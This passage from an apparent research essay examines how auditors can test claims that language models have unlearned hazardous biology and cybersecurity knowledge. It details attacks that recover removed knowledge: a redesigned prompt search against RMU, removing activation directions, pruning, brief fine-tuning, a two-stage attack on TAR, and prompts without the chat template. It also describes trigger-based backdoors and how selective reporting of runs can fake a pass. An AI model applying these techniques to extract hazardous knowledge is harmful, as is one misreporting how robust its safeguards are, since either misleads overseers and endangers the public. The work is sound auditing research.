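A developer can describe a forget set without sharing it. To build their cybersecurity forget set, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for about twenty phrases, such as "binary exploitation" and "firmware extraction", and had a language model filter the results. The list has no phrases about phishing or password cracking, though broader ones such as "red team" may have brought in some pages on them. An auditor who has the list knows which topics to test for leftover knowledge, and sharing the list is much less dangerous than sharing the texts.

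### Hyperparameters

Li and colleagues chose these settings for RMU:

| Model | Layer ℓ | Strength c | Retain weight α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1200 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1600 |

The layer is probably the most useful of these to an auditor. RMU calculates its loss at layer ℓ and changes weights only in that layer and the two before it. In Zephyr-7B these are layers 5, 6 and 7, so the other 29 layers are unchanged. Li and colleagues admit that, because it edits only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

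How the developer chose the layer matters too. Li and colleagues searched from the third layer to the last. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, criticise this kind of search and choose layers with causal tracing. They add noise to a prompt so that the model gets the answer wrong, then restore the original activations one component at a time to see which ones help recover the right answer. If a developer chose a layer by search, the auditor learns that editing it gave good scores, but not whether the knowledge was stored there.

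The strength c is hard to interpret alone. A value of 6.5 was enough for Zephyr-7B, while the other two models needed 300, presumably because their activations are larger. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* examines how c affects the alignment between the activations for hazardous text and the random direction, and which values suit different layers. The retain weight α sets how heavily training penalizes changes to the model's activations on ordinary text. If it is very high, an auditor might suspect that the developer put protecting the model's general scores ahead of forgetting.

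For NPO, the auditor would want β, the weight on the retain loss, and the number of training steps. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) used a β of 0.9. Zhang and colleagues settled on β values of 1 and 10 in two toy experiments that differed only in how far apart the forget and retain data were.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the retain weight on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, raising the weight from 0 to 2 made the unlearned model more like one trained without them, but raising it further to 5 made it less so. They set the weight to 5 when the model had to forget half of the data, and to 12 when it had to forget 90%. An auditor who knew that the weight was 5 couldn't tell whether that was sensible without also knowing how much the developer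 was trying to remove.

A developer's use of published settings should not reassure an auditor, because *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that settings tuned for one model or dataset frequently fail on another. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested nine methods on models that handle both images and text, and found that without proper tuning, many settings damaged the knowledge meant to be kept as much as the knowledge targeted for removal.

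### The attacks a developer rehearsed

Some methods, such as TAR, train the model to withstand simulated fine-tuning, though RMU and NPO do not. The auditor needs to know the simulated attacker's number of steps, learning rate and training text. Otherwise the auditor may accidentally run almost the same attack, and a pass would show only that the model resists the attack it was trained against.

A developer can also test attacks while choosing settings. *RepSelect* (2026) tuned each method it compared by unlearning a model, trying to make it relearn, and preferring settings under which harmful text stayed improbable afterwards. If a developer did this, the statement "we did not train against an adversary" would be true but misleading.

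### Code and seeds

A description of an unlearning run can leave out details of how the method was applied. Li and colleagues adapted LLMU, a method they used for comparison, by stopping after a fixed number of steps, removing the question-and-answer format, and cutting each text sample to 200 characters, or about two sentences. An auditor who read only that the developer had applied LLMU to a collection of scientific papers would be unlikely to guess that the samples were so short, but would quickly find this in the code.

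Besides RMU's random vector, the seeds may determine the order of the texts and which texts the developer used. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested two methods, one of them NPO, on different random samples of forget data and found that the average result varied significantly with the sample. A method could therefore appear to improve only because its samples were easier. With the code, seeds, data and original weights, an auditor can repeat the run and compare the result with the model the developer submitted.

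### The runs a developer threw away

Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, none of which removes the knowledge, but each has a 5% chance of passing some test by luck. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. An auditor who sees only the run that passed would think the chance of a false pass was 5%.

Searches of this size are normal. For LLMU alone, Li and colleagues searched a grid of four learning rates, three numbers of steps and three weights on the forget loss, which makes 36 combinations. With 36 independent runs, the chance of at least one lucky pass would be 84%.

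Even a single run can involve a hidden choice, because the developer can stop it at any point. Zhang and colleagues plot each method at the training epoch where it forgot best. Their comparison is fair because they treat all the methods alike and average over five seeds. But a developer who picked the best epoch for one model would be choosing among as many candidates as there were epochs.

The 64% is probably too high for real runs, which tend to pass or fail together because they start from the same model and use the same forget set. The effect of luck also depends on the size of the test. On the 1,273 biology questions in the later version of WMDP, a model that guessed at random would typically score within a point or two of 25%, so luck can't explain a drop in score from 64% to 31%. Luck could easily matter in a small test, such as the automated jailbreak that Li and colleagues tried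 on their unlearned Yi-34B with one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt.

A worse problem, I would argue, is easy to miss in the arithmetic.

A hyperparameter search favours settings that do well on the test, whatever the reason. *RepSelect* ran 30 trials per method, using a program that chose new settings based on earlier results, and its main comparison averages the best 10. At the median trial, the competing methods achieved almost no unlearning in most cases. *RepSelect*'s own method did much better at the median, though its designers had an obvious interest in that result. If most runs of a method fail, an auditor has more reason to suspect that a run passed by fitting the test.

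*OpenUnlearning* (2025) defends some of this tuning. Researchers don't normally tune a model on its test data, because the model has to work on data it hasn't seen. In unlearning, the developer knows exactly what the model should forget, so it is reasonable to tune the model based on its results on the forget set. This argument seems right when the forget set is a list of customers' records, but it is less convincing for hazardous biology, where the forget set is only a sample of what the developer wants to remove.

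The auditor's remedy is to run a test that the developer did not use to choose the model, because that test still has its original 5% chance of a false pass. If the developer chose its model by WMDP-Bio score and a certain kind of fine-tuning test, repeating those tests on the same weights adds almost no evidence. The record of runs shows the auditor which tests the developer has already used to choose the model.

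Researchers already disclose some of this. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) tuned its methods on a cheap substitute measure and ran the full evaluation only on its final models, mainly because each full evaluation cost about $180 in fees for the grading language model. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) reports trying thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for choosing which words to unlearn, noticing a trend, and then adding 0.9, which it used in some of its final results. From those few sentences, a reader learns how many thresholds were tried and that 0.9 was added after the others.

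Sometimes the developer combines runs instead of keeping only one. *UnlearningSoup* blends the weights of several models to find a better one. No single set of hyperparameters describes the blended model, so the auditor would need the settings for each original model and the proportions in which they were blended.

### Describing, showing and running

A developer can disclose a method by describing it in writing, by sharing code that the auditor can read, or by letting the auditor run the procedure without reading its code.

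A written description is the easiest to provide, and it is enough for an auditor to choose sensible tests, but the writer decides what to include. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* surveyed how unlearning benchmarks choose their hyperparameters. Some papers didn't report how they chose them, so the survey had to rely on the released code.

Readable code contains details that nobody thought to mention, such as the 200-character limit. Auditors still need the settings file and the seeds, because the same code can produce a very good or a very bad run. Disclosing the code also reveals the most to anyone who might copy the method.

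An auditor who can run the procedure but not read it supplies a model and a forget set and gets back an unlearned model. They could train a model on biographies of invented people, as in TOFU, use the procedure to remove some of the biographies, and compare the result with a model trained without those. Because the people are invented, the model couldn't have learned about them from other data, so the auditor knows what a clean removal would look like. They can also run the procedure many times to measure how often it works, without relying on the developer's record. But they can't see whether the program treats some inputs specially, and they have to take the developer's word that this program produced the model under audit.

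This last arrangement may also reveal more than the developer intends. If the procedure is RMU and the auditor keeps the returned weights, subtracting the original weights shows that only three neighbouring layers have changed. This reveals which layer RMU targets, and averaging the activations there gives a good estimate of c·u. To keep both secret, the developer would have to return only test results, so the auditor could no longer fine-tune the unlearned model.

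## Attacks built for a particular unlearning method

An auditor who knows that a developer used RMU can design a test around how RMU works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this an adaptive attack, meaning one built after the designers have fully specified their defence, using knowledge of how it works. For unlearning, "method-specific attack" is a clearer name. Running a published attack with its usual settings does not count, even if the auditor has read all of the developer's code.

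A failed attack, like a failed fine-tuning attempt, doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The unlearning method may have interfered with the attack without removing the knowledge.

### Why a standard prompt search fails on RMU

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is an automated way of getting a model to answer a question it would normally refuse. It adds a string of text to the question and keeps changing the string until the model is likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase, usually one that agrees to help. It chooses the changes using gradients, which estimate how much each would raise the probability of that phrase.

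Li and colleagues tried GCG on a model treated with RMU and couldn't extract the hazardous answers. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* traces the failure to the gradients, which are close to zero on hazardous text. The reason is roughly that a word in the prompt can influence the reply only through the activations at the edited layer, so:

effect of a word on the reply = (effect of the word on the activations) × (effect of the activations on the reply)

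RMU gives all hazardous text nearly the same activations, so changing a word barely affects them. The gradient GCG uses to choose word substitutions is therefore close to zero, so it can't guide the search.

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation* counts this as robustness because it makes the attack harder. That is reasonable, but only for an attacker who uses GCG, and a useless gradient doesn't show that the model has lost the answer.

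Łucki and colleagues found another problem, which a better gradient would not fix. When they gave an RMU model a hazardous question and the first part of a correct answer, it continued with nonsense. GCG tries to make the model start its reply in a certain way, so even if the search succeeded perfectly, the model would produce nonsense after that opening.

### A precedent from image recognition

Researchers working on image classifiers had run into the same problem. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but a classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually find these images by following gradients.

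Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, presented at a leading 2018 conference, whose designers claimed that they worked even against attackers with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they left attackers without a useful gradient to follow, although images that fooled the classifier still existed. The researchers designed attacks for these seven defences and defeated six completely and one partially.

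One defence resized each image at random and added a random border before classifying it. Its designers had dismissed an attack covering a larger range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the random choices and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Another defence converted pixel values into a stepped code, which has no gradient. The designers' own attack reduced accuracy only to 50%. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by substituting a smooth approximation of the steps when calculating the gradient.

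Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the accuracy of the other two defences, which trained classifiers on adversarial examples, below what the designers had claimed. They knew exactly how the training worked, so knowing a method doesn't guarantee that an attack on it will succeed.

Athalye and colleagues also think that designers should assume, at the very least, that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. In their view, a claim can't be tested without a complete description of the defence, including all the hyperparameters. After corresponding with the designers of one defeated defence, they note that it may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it processes images. A developer might say the same about a secret unlearning method.

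Two years later, most designers were testing their defences against adaptive attacks of their own. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen such defences and got around all of them. For each one, they read the paper and source code, wrote down why the defence might fail, and designed an attack to test that idea. Their attacks were simpler than the designers' own. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that nobody can automate the design of such attacks.

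Tramèr and colleagues found that designers often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Many attacks also optimised the wrong objective, so even a perfect search could have failed to fool the classifier. GCG has the same fault when used against RMU.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same pattern in defences for language models. They got past twelve defences, most of which had almost never failed in their originally reported tests. For images, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness, proofs and reasonable efficiency. The few that survive adaptive attacks have serious limits, such as lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

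Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of obfuscated gradients, such as a gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one. A blind auditor could look for these symptoms, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that they don't appear in every case, so finding none of them doesn't rule out the problem.

### How Łucki and colleagues tested RMU

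Łucki and colleagues applied this approach to unlearning. They tested the publicly available RMU version of Zephyr-7B, the small language model that Li and colleagues had used, and an NPO version they made themselves. For comparison, they trained another version with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), a common form of safety training, to prefer refusing over giving a hazardous answer. DPO isn't meant to remove knowledge, so if unlearning does remove it, the unlearned models should resist attacks better than the DPO model.

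Łucki and colleagues gave themselves white-box access and assumed that an attacker also has the original model. This is a stricter standard than Li and colleagues used in their claim about RMU, which Łucki and colleagues say assumed an attacker with black-box access. But it is the right standard for a claim that the knowledge is absent from the model.

They began by talking to the RMU model. When they asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, it started with sensible advice about washing hands but gradually broke down into meaningless numbered lists. They then looked at the activations for a hazardous question. From the first syllable of "virulence" onwards, the layer 7 activations for almost every token pointed in nearly the same direction, which didn't happen in the original model. RMU seems to act like a switch that adds noise to everything in the text after the model detects a hazardous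 term.

They used this to redesign the prompt search, building on a newer algorithm than GCG. The new search looks for text to put before the question that will keep the model from recognising the topic. It compares the model's activations with those of the original model at the layers RMU had edited, and gives more weight to the early tokens because noise that starts early affects everything after it. They ran the search on six questions and then tested the resulting text on the whole benchmark.

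The redesigned search raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. It recovered about 70% of the accuracy that RMU had removed.

Auditors who run prompt searches should not judge success only by whether the model sounds helpful, because they could overestimate or underestimate how much knowledge a prompt has recovered. Łucki and colleagues found it fairly easy to make the RMU model fluent again, but its fluent answers were often wrong and overconfident. Some of the prompts that restored the most multiple-choice accuracy didn't restore fluent conversation.

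### Removing a direction from the activations

Łucki and colleagues got their best result on RMU by removing a direction from the model's activations, without searching for prompts. Activations are vectors with thousands of dimensions. If unlearning pushes the activations for hazardous text in a consistent direction, a tester can estimate that direction by comparing the average activations of the unlearned and original models on the same text. The tester can then remove that component from the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. Other researchers had already shown that models' refusals depend on a direction of this type, and Łucki and colleagues looked for an unlearning direction at every layer.

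Accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's, and the MMLU score barely changed. For NPO, WMDP-Bio accuracy rose only to 45.1%.

The difference makes sense because RMU, unlike NPO, has a single fixed vector to remove. Łucki and colleagues found that removing the direction from layers 5, 6 and 7, which RMU edits, was enough to recover everything. Removing it from layer 7 alone gave 56.7%, so the activations there must still have contained a good deal of information about the question, alongside the noise. For NPO and DPO, removing the direction at a single layer gave at most about 38%.

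They also identified the weights that did most to suppress the knowledge and pruned them (set them to zero). For RMU, these were 0.9% of the weights. The logit lens, which converts the activations after each layer into a guess at the answer, recovered almost nothing from the RMU model. Fine-tuning, their remaining test, brought back most of the knowledge in the RMU model.

| WMDP-Bio accuracy (%) | RMU | NPO | DPO |
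|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Pruning | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Redesigned prompt search | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Removing directions | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

RMU resisted the logit lens best but did worse than ordinary safety training on the three other tests in the table. An auditor who looked only for answers in the activations would have ranked RMU first.

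Łucki and colleagues think NPO may remove knowledge more deeply than RMU, but they adapted their tests more closely to RMU. Their NPO model had also lost more of its general ability, scoring 52.1 on MMLU against 58.1 for the original model, so some of its resistance to the tests may come from that loss.

In their cybersecurity tests, removing directions at every layer of the NPO model broke it, and its MMLU score fell to about chance. An auditor who looked only at its 23.4% score on the cybersecurity questions could easily conclude that the unlearning had withstood the attack. When they removed a direction only at layer 15, the MMLU score stayed at 55.4% and accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 35.0%, slightly above the 32.7% before the attack.

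A strong attack can also make successful unlearning look like a failure. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, warns that some attacks on a model's numerical inputs can make it produce knowledge it never had. This is unlikely to explain the results for RMU. A piece of text chosen using six questions can't contain the answers to more than a thousand others, and removing a component from the activations doesn't add any knowledge of biology. To check this, an auditor could run the same attack on a control model.

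### Which tests needed the method

Łucki and colleagues list what each of their tests needs from the original model and the forget set. They don't list knowledge of the unlearning method, but their descriptions show which tests relied on it.

| Test | Knowledge of the method | Original model | Forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Helps |
| Pruning | No | No | Helps |
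| Removing directions | No | Helps | Helps |
| Redesigned prompt search | Yes, for RMU | Yes | No |

Of the five tests, only the prompt search used details of RMU, namely the edited layers and the way the noise persists. The search also needed the original model, but an attacker without it could instead use a copy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning had restored its knowledge.

The most successful test on RMU, removing directions from the model's activations, didn't require knowing the unlearning method. It did benefit from access to the original model, which a developer would usually keep secret, so Łucki and colleagues also tried the test without that model. They estimated each direction by comparing the unlearned model's activations on hazardous questions with its activations on harmless text, from either Wikipedia or MMLU questions.

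| WMDP-Bio accuracy (%) | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the original model | 64.9 | 45.7 | 56.1 |
| Without it, Wikipedia text | 52.5 | 49.4 | 47.8 |
| Without it, MMLU questions | 54.6 | 42.2 | 56.1 |

(The figures with the original model differ a little from those in the main results because they come from a separate set of runs.)

Without the original model, the test recovered about 70% of what RMU had removed. An auditor with neither the method nor the original model could therefore have refuted an absence claim, but would have overestimated how hard it is to recover all of the knowledge, which matters for a cost claim. On NPO, the test worked better without the original model than with it when the harmless text came from Wikipedia, so removing directions could recover more than 45.1% from that model.

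The test still took some care, because a few tokens with very unusual activations in Zephyr-7B distorted the averages until Łucki and colleagues excluded them. An auditor who had not excluded them might have passed the model.

### What knowing the method added

The study shows that adapting a test to the unlearning method makes the test more effective, but it arguably doesn't measure the value of disclosure. Li and colleagues had already published RMU, so Łucki and colleagues knew the method from the start, and no equally skilled team tried to attack the same model without that knowledge.

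I think this objection is right, and the results for the prompt search support it. Łucki and colleagues also ran the search on the NPO and DPO models, without the parts they had designed for RMU. Accuracy rose by 16.5 points for NPO and 21.1 for DPO, compared with 24 for RMU. Much of the gain on RMU may therefore have come from general improvements, such as the newer algorithm and the comparison with the original model. Testing this would require running the search on RMU with and without the RMU-specific parts.

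The closest thing to a comparison is an experiment in their appendix. They suspected that RMU, which edits early layers, mostly reacts to the surface form of words. They first inserted stray characters into the benchmark questions at regular intervals, trying 13 types of insertion at 6 frequencies, but accuracy didn't change significantly. They then made small changes only where the layer 7 activations showed the noise starting. On the questions altered in this way, the RMU model's accuracy came within 2.2 points of the original model's.

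The model was the same and the changes were similar, but the successful version used information about where to make them. That information came partly from RMU's published description, which gives the layer, and partly from the direction that Łucki and colleagues had already calculated. The altered questions also raised accuracy by up to 29% on an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model. This suggests that an attack developed against a method on one model may also work on others.

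Omitting the chat template is another example, and it takes almost no effort. Chat models usually receive questions inside this standard template, which marks who is speaking. Łucki and colleagues first trained their DPO model using only text in the template, and it scored 28.7% on WMDP-Bio with the template and 46.8% without it. When they trained only on text without the template, the protection was weaker for questions that used it. In their final NPO and DPO models, they applied the template to half of the training examples. An auditor who knew that a developer had used only templated text would immediately try the questions without the template, while a blind auditor might not think of it.

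Reading the code can help in the same way. The filter in Embedding-Corrupted Prompts uses a detector to decide which prompts are hazardous. Łucki and colleagues found two types of detector in the code and sketched a different way to get past each, but didn't test these ideas.

Knowing how an unlearning method works is not enough to test it well. Li and colleagues developed RMU, yet they tested it with a search that couldn't have worked on it. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation* explained why the search failed and counted the failure in RMU's favor. Developers want their methods to pass, whereas Łucki and colleagues wanted to find out whether RMU could fail. Disclosure probably helps mostly by giving the details to someone who is trying to disprove the unlearning claim.

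A capable blind auditor could also have worked out much of the information Łucki and colleagues used. The nonsense answers and nearly identical activations are easy to see, and an auditor who also had the original weights could have found the edited layers by subtracting them from the unlearned model's weights. With RMU, disclosure might therefore mainly have saved time. It would matter more for a method whose effects are less obvious.

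### Newer methods and ready-made tests

Shankar and colleagues report that most published evaluations of unlearned language models assume an attacker who can only send prompts. They think this understates the threat for most real deployments. The next level up in their ranking is an attacker who knows which unlearning procedure the developer used, and they say such information is freely available for every major open-source model family.

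*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tests eight unlearning methods with ready-made prompts. These prompts rewrite the WMDP-Bio questions, for instance as a poem, as a conversation or in another language, or put unrelated text in front of them. They succeeded only against ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), where filler text in Hindi raised accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original Zephyr-7B. Nobody designed the Hindi text for ELM, so a test that ignores the method can still find a weakness by luck.

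Jang and colleagues describe RMU as robust knowledge removal, but Łucki and colleagues recovered the full accuracy of Zephyr-7B after it was treated with RMU. The two studies assumed very different access, since Jang and colleagues considered an attacker who sees only the model's outputs and their probabilities. A developer claiming that RMU had removed the knowledge could still cite Jang and colleagues' study, which tested eight methods with many prompts and found no significant recovery from RMU, and the claim would be false.

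Their own results contained a hint of this. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers were in the right format, and about 40% of those were correct, well above chance. Their linear probes found nothing after RMU, much like those of Li and colleagues.

Jang and colleagues are more cautious about TAR and three other methods. These also withstood the researchers' prompts, but all four models had lost general ability, which might partly explain their resistance.

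*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) covers newer methods, including SimNPO and OrthoGrad, and tries three jailbreaks on each. One of the jailbreaks takes the model through a fixed conversation before asking the question. The researchers adapted its scoring to the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, but they used the same conversation for every unlearning method.

Attacks designed for one method can also become ready-made tests. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* ran activation, prompt-search and pruning tests on several variants of RMU, with and without its proposed fix. These types of test are right for RMU, but when a model has a new fix, an auditor should ask whether the researchers redesigned the attacks to target it, since Tramèr and colleagues found that people often skip this step.

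An auditor can do something more systematic with the original model, even without the method. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare a model's activations before and after unlearning. Let Y record whether a text was in the forget set, and let B and U be the activations for that text in the original and unlearned models. They split the information that each model carries about Y into two parts:

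I(Y; B) = information only in B + information in both

I(Y; U) = information only in U + information in both

Unlearning removed the information found only in B, while the information found in both models survived. Training two simple classifiers, one on each model's activations, to predict Y while agreeing with each other gives a lower-bound estimate of the surviving information. A high value is therefore a reliable warning, but a low value doesn't prove that nothing is left.

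Goel and colleagues found that a simple classifier could still pick out the forget set from the unlearned model's activations for all the major algorithms they tried, on both TOFU and a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter text. The information left in the activations also correlated with vulnerability to attacks that try to reconstruct the data. The classifier test suits privacy claims better than claims about hazardous knowledge, because a model's activations might reveal that a text belongs to the forget set even if the model can't output what the text contained.

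Comparisons of this type could miss a weakness that somebody had put there on purpose. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model appeared to have lost the targeted knowledge but reproduced it when the prompt contained a specific trigger. The trigger works much like a key in Kerckhoffs's sense. An auditor who didn't know it could run thousands of prompts without guessing it, but might find it on the first day if given the training code and data.

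## Tests that need no knowledge of the method

Designing an attack around one unlearning method takes skill and time, and an auditor who has the model's weights may not need to do it. The auditor can instead fine-tune the model briefly, which requires no knowledge of the method and in published experiments has usually brought most of the knowledge back. This is a developer's best argument for keeping its method secret, because an auditor gains little from learning the method if fine-tuning has already shown that the knowledge is still there.

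### What brief fine-tuning recovers

Che and colleagues tested this on 65 models. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions of the model during each run, and added one model released by TAR's designers. They ran the same 11 attacks on all of them. Five attacks used prompts, and the other six tampered with the model itself by perturbing its activations, pruning its weights or fine-tuning it.

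The table gives the best version from three of the methods. Accuracy is measured on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 0.25, and the MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

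Tampering recovered everything that ELM had suppressed and about 70% of what RMU had suppressed. The prompt attacks alone would have made RMU look much better. TAR resisted tampering, but its MT-Bench score shows that the model could barely write, so Che and colleagues call its robustness unremarkable.

The fine-tuning attacks were short. Che and colleagues say they kept every run within 16 steps, but the settings in their appendix include four runs of 25 or 50 steps, so some of the best scores may have taken more than 16. This hardly affects the conclusion, because a single step on 64 extracts from non-hazardous biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

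Łucki and colleagues needed even less text. They fine-tuned their RMU version of Zephyr-7B on 10 examples from the retain set, and its accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The model lost less than 2 points on MMLU. Because the text was so short and unrelated, nearly all of the recovered knowledge must have come from the weights. The same 10 examples brought the NPO model to 52.7% and the safety-trained DPO model to 57.0%, and 1,000 examples fully restored accuracy in all three.

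For NPO, this was better than any of the attacks in the previous section. For RMU, it beat the redesigned prompt search, the only one of those attacks that used the method, and did worse only than removing directions from the activations.

Fine-tuning also takes little compute. Che and colleagues count how many times each attack has to run text through the model, and put fine-tuning at 16 or fewer runs, compared with 5,120 to 25,600 for the GCG prompt search.

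Fine-tuning can also help an auditor estimate what untried prompts might recover. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues then tried an attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the team members from the institute knew how it worked. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. An auditor could therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what prompts could recover from a model that the public will only reach through a chat window. However, all 65 models came from the same original model, and results from most of the tampering attacks were poor predictors of results on a different biology test from the institute.

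Developers seldom report tests like these. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most leading open-weight models don't cover tampering. The one exception it found was gpt-oss, which OpenAI fine-tuned adversarially before release. So an auditor who spends an afternoon fine-tuning a model may well learn something that the developer's report leaves out.

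Auditors can use fine-tuning to refute a claim that a model lacks certain knowledge, without any help from the developer. The case for disclosure therefore has to rest on the models where fine-tuning fails to refute the claim.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is a method for producing such models. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, begin with an ordinary unlearning step that pushes the activations for hazardous text towards random vectors. On its own this step does little against fine-tuning, which raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 27.3% to an average of 61.6%. They then repeat the following cycle 750 times:

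1. Starting from the current weights, fine-tune the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At points along the way, measure how well the attacked model handles hazardous text.
3. Go back to the weights from before the attack and adjust them so that the same attack would have worked less well.

The quantity they minimise is:

L = λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low when the attacked model is still bad at hazardous text, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_retain is low when the model, before any attack, still behaves normally on ordinary text. Unlike the losses for RMU and NPO, which depend only on the current model, TAR's loss also depends on what the model would become if somebody fine-tuned it.

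The choice of L_TR affected how long the attacker's training loss stayed high. Tamirisa and colleagues first made the obvious choice, which was to maximize that loss. It rose sharply for the first few steps and then quickly fell, so an auditor who stopped after a few steps might have passed a model that would have failed a slightly longer test. When the researchers instead used a loss that rewards the attacked model for making its next-word predictions as uncertain as possible, the attacker's loss stayed high for all 64 steps.

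The result was tested with 26 fine-tuning attacks on biology, most of them 500 steps long. Scores are percent accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and the attacked scores are averages over all 26 attacks.

| Model | Before attacks | After attacks | Other subjects, before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| LLMU | 29.9 | 61.3 | 65.5 |
| TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 |

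TAR trained the model against 64 simulated attack steps, and the model then resisted about 500 real ones. However, its score on other subjects fell by more than 12 points. The developer can adjust the balance between resistance and performance on other subjects by changing λ_TR. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, the model scored 62.5% on other subjects, but the attacks raised its WMDP-Bio score to 39.9%.

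### Attacks missing from the training

An early version of TAR was vulnerable to a two-stage attack that fine-tunes the model first on harmless text from the retain set and then on biology. Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the training, and also trained a model without it for comparison. After the full 500-step attack, the model trained without the 64-step version scored 58.7% on WMDP-Bio, while the model trained with it scored only 29.7%.

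This is the closest published measure of how useful a list of the training attacks is. The model without two-stage training averaged 44.9% across all 26 attacks. Two of these were two-stage attacks, so the other 24 must have averaged about 44%, which is what a blind auditor who picked one of them at random would have seen on average. An informed auditor would have noticed that the list lacked a two-stage attack, tried one, and seen the model reach 59%. That is a large difference for a cost claim. The blind auditor could have found the same weakness by running all 26 attacks, so the list mainly saves work, provided that the auditor thinks of the right attack.

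Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. TAR's resistance varied against some learning rates outside the range used in training, and against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Anyone who knew that the simulated attacks had all changed the full set of weights would try LoRA, the best-known technique of this type, early.

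It also helps an auditor to know how many attack steps the developer simulated in training. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each for 1,000 steps. The versions trained against longer simulated attacks resisted for longer. An auditor who knew that a developer had trained against 16 steps would have a rough idea of how much longer the test should run.

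Che and colleagues trained their own TAR models against simulated attacks of 16 steps, and five of the nine fine-tuning runs in their appendix lasted 16 steps or fewer. This overlap may partly explain TAR's good score in their results. Readers can check for the overlap because Che and colleagues published both sets of settings.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text, the test that exposes RMU, would also have missed TAR's weaknesses. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics, its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, as a normal model's would, but its WMDP-Bio score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

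An auditor who doesn't know the unlearning method still has some clues. Current TAR models show an obvious general loss of ability. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model did badly on other subjects as well. A model that had never learned biology should keep most of its other abilities after biology fine-tuning, so a broad loss of ability suggests that the developer trained it to resist. But these clues depend on side effects of TAR that researchers are trying to eliminate.

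### The same attack with different settings

An auditor who chooses the right kind of attack can still reach the wrong conclusion because of how the attack is set up. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined claims that certain safeguards survive fine-tuning, including TAR and RepNoise, which makes the activations for harmful text look like random noise. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), they repeated the original attacks with small changes to the random seeds, training code, learning rate schedule, prompt template and fine-tuning data, and changes like these overturned the original conclusions.

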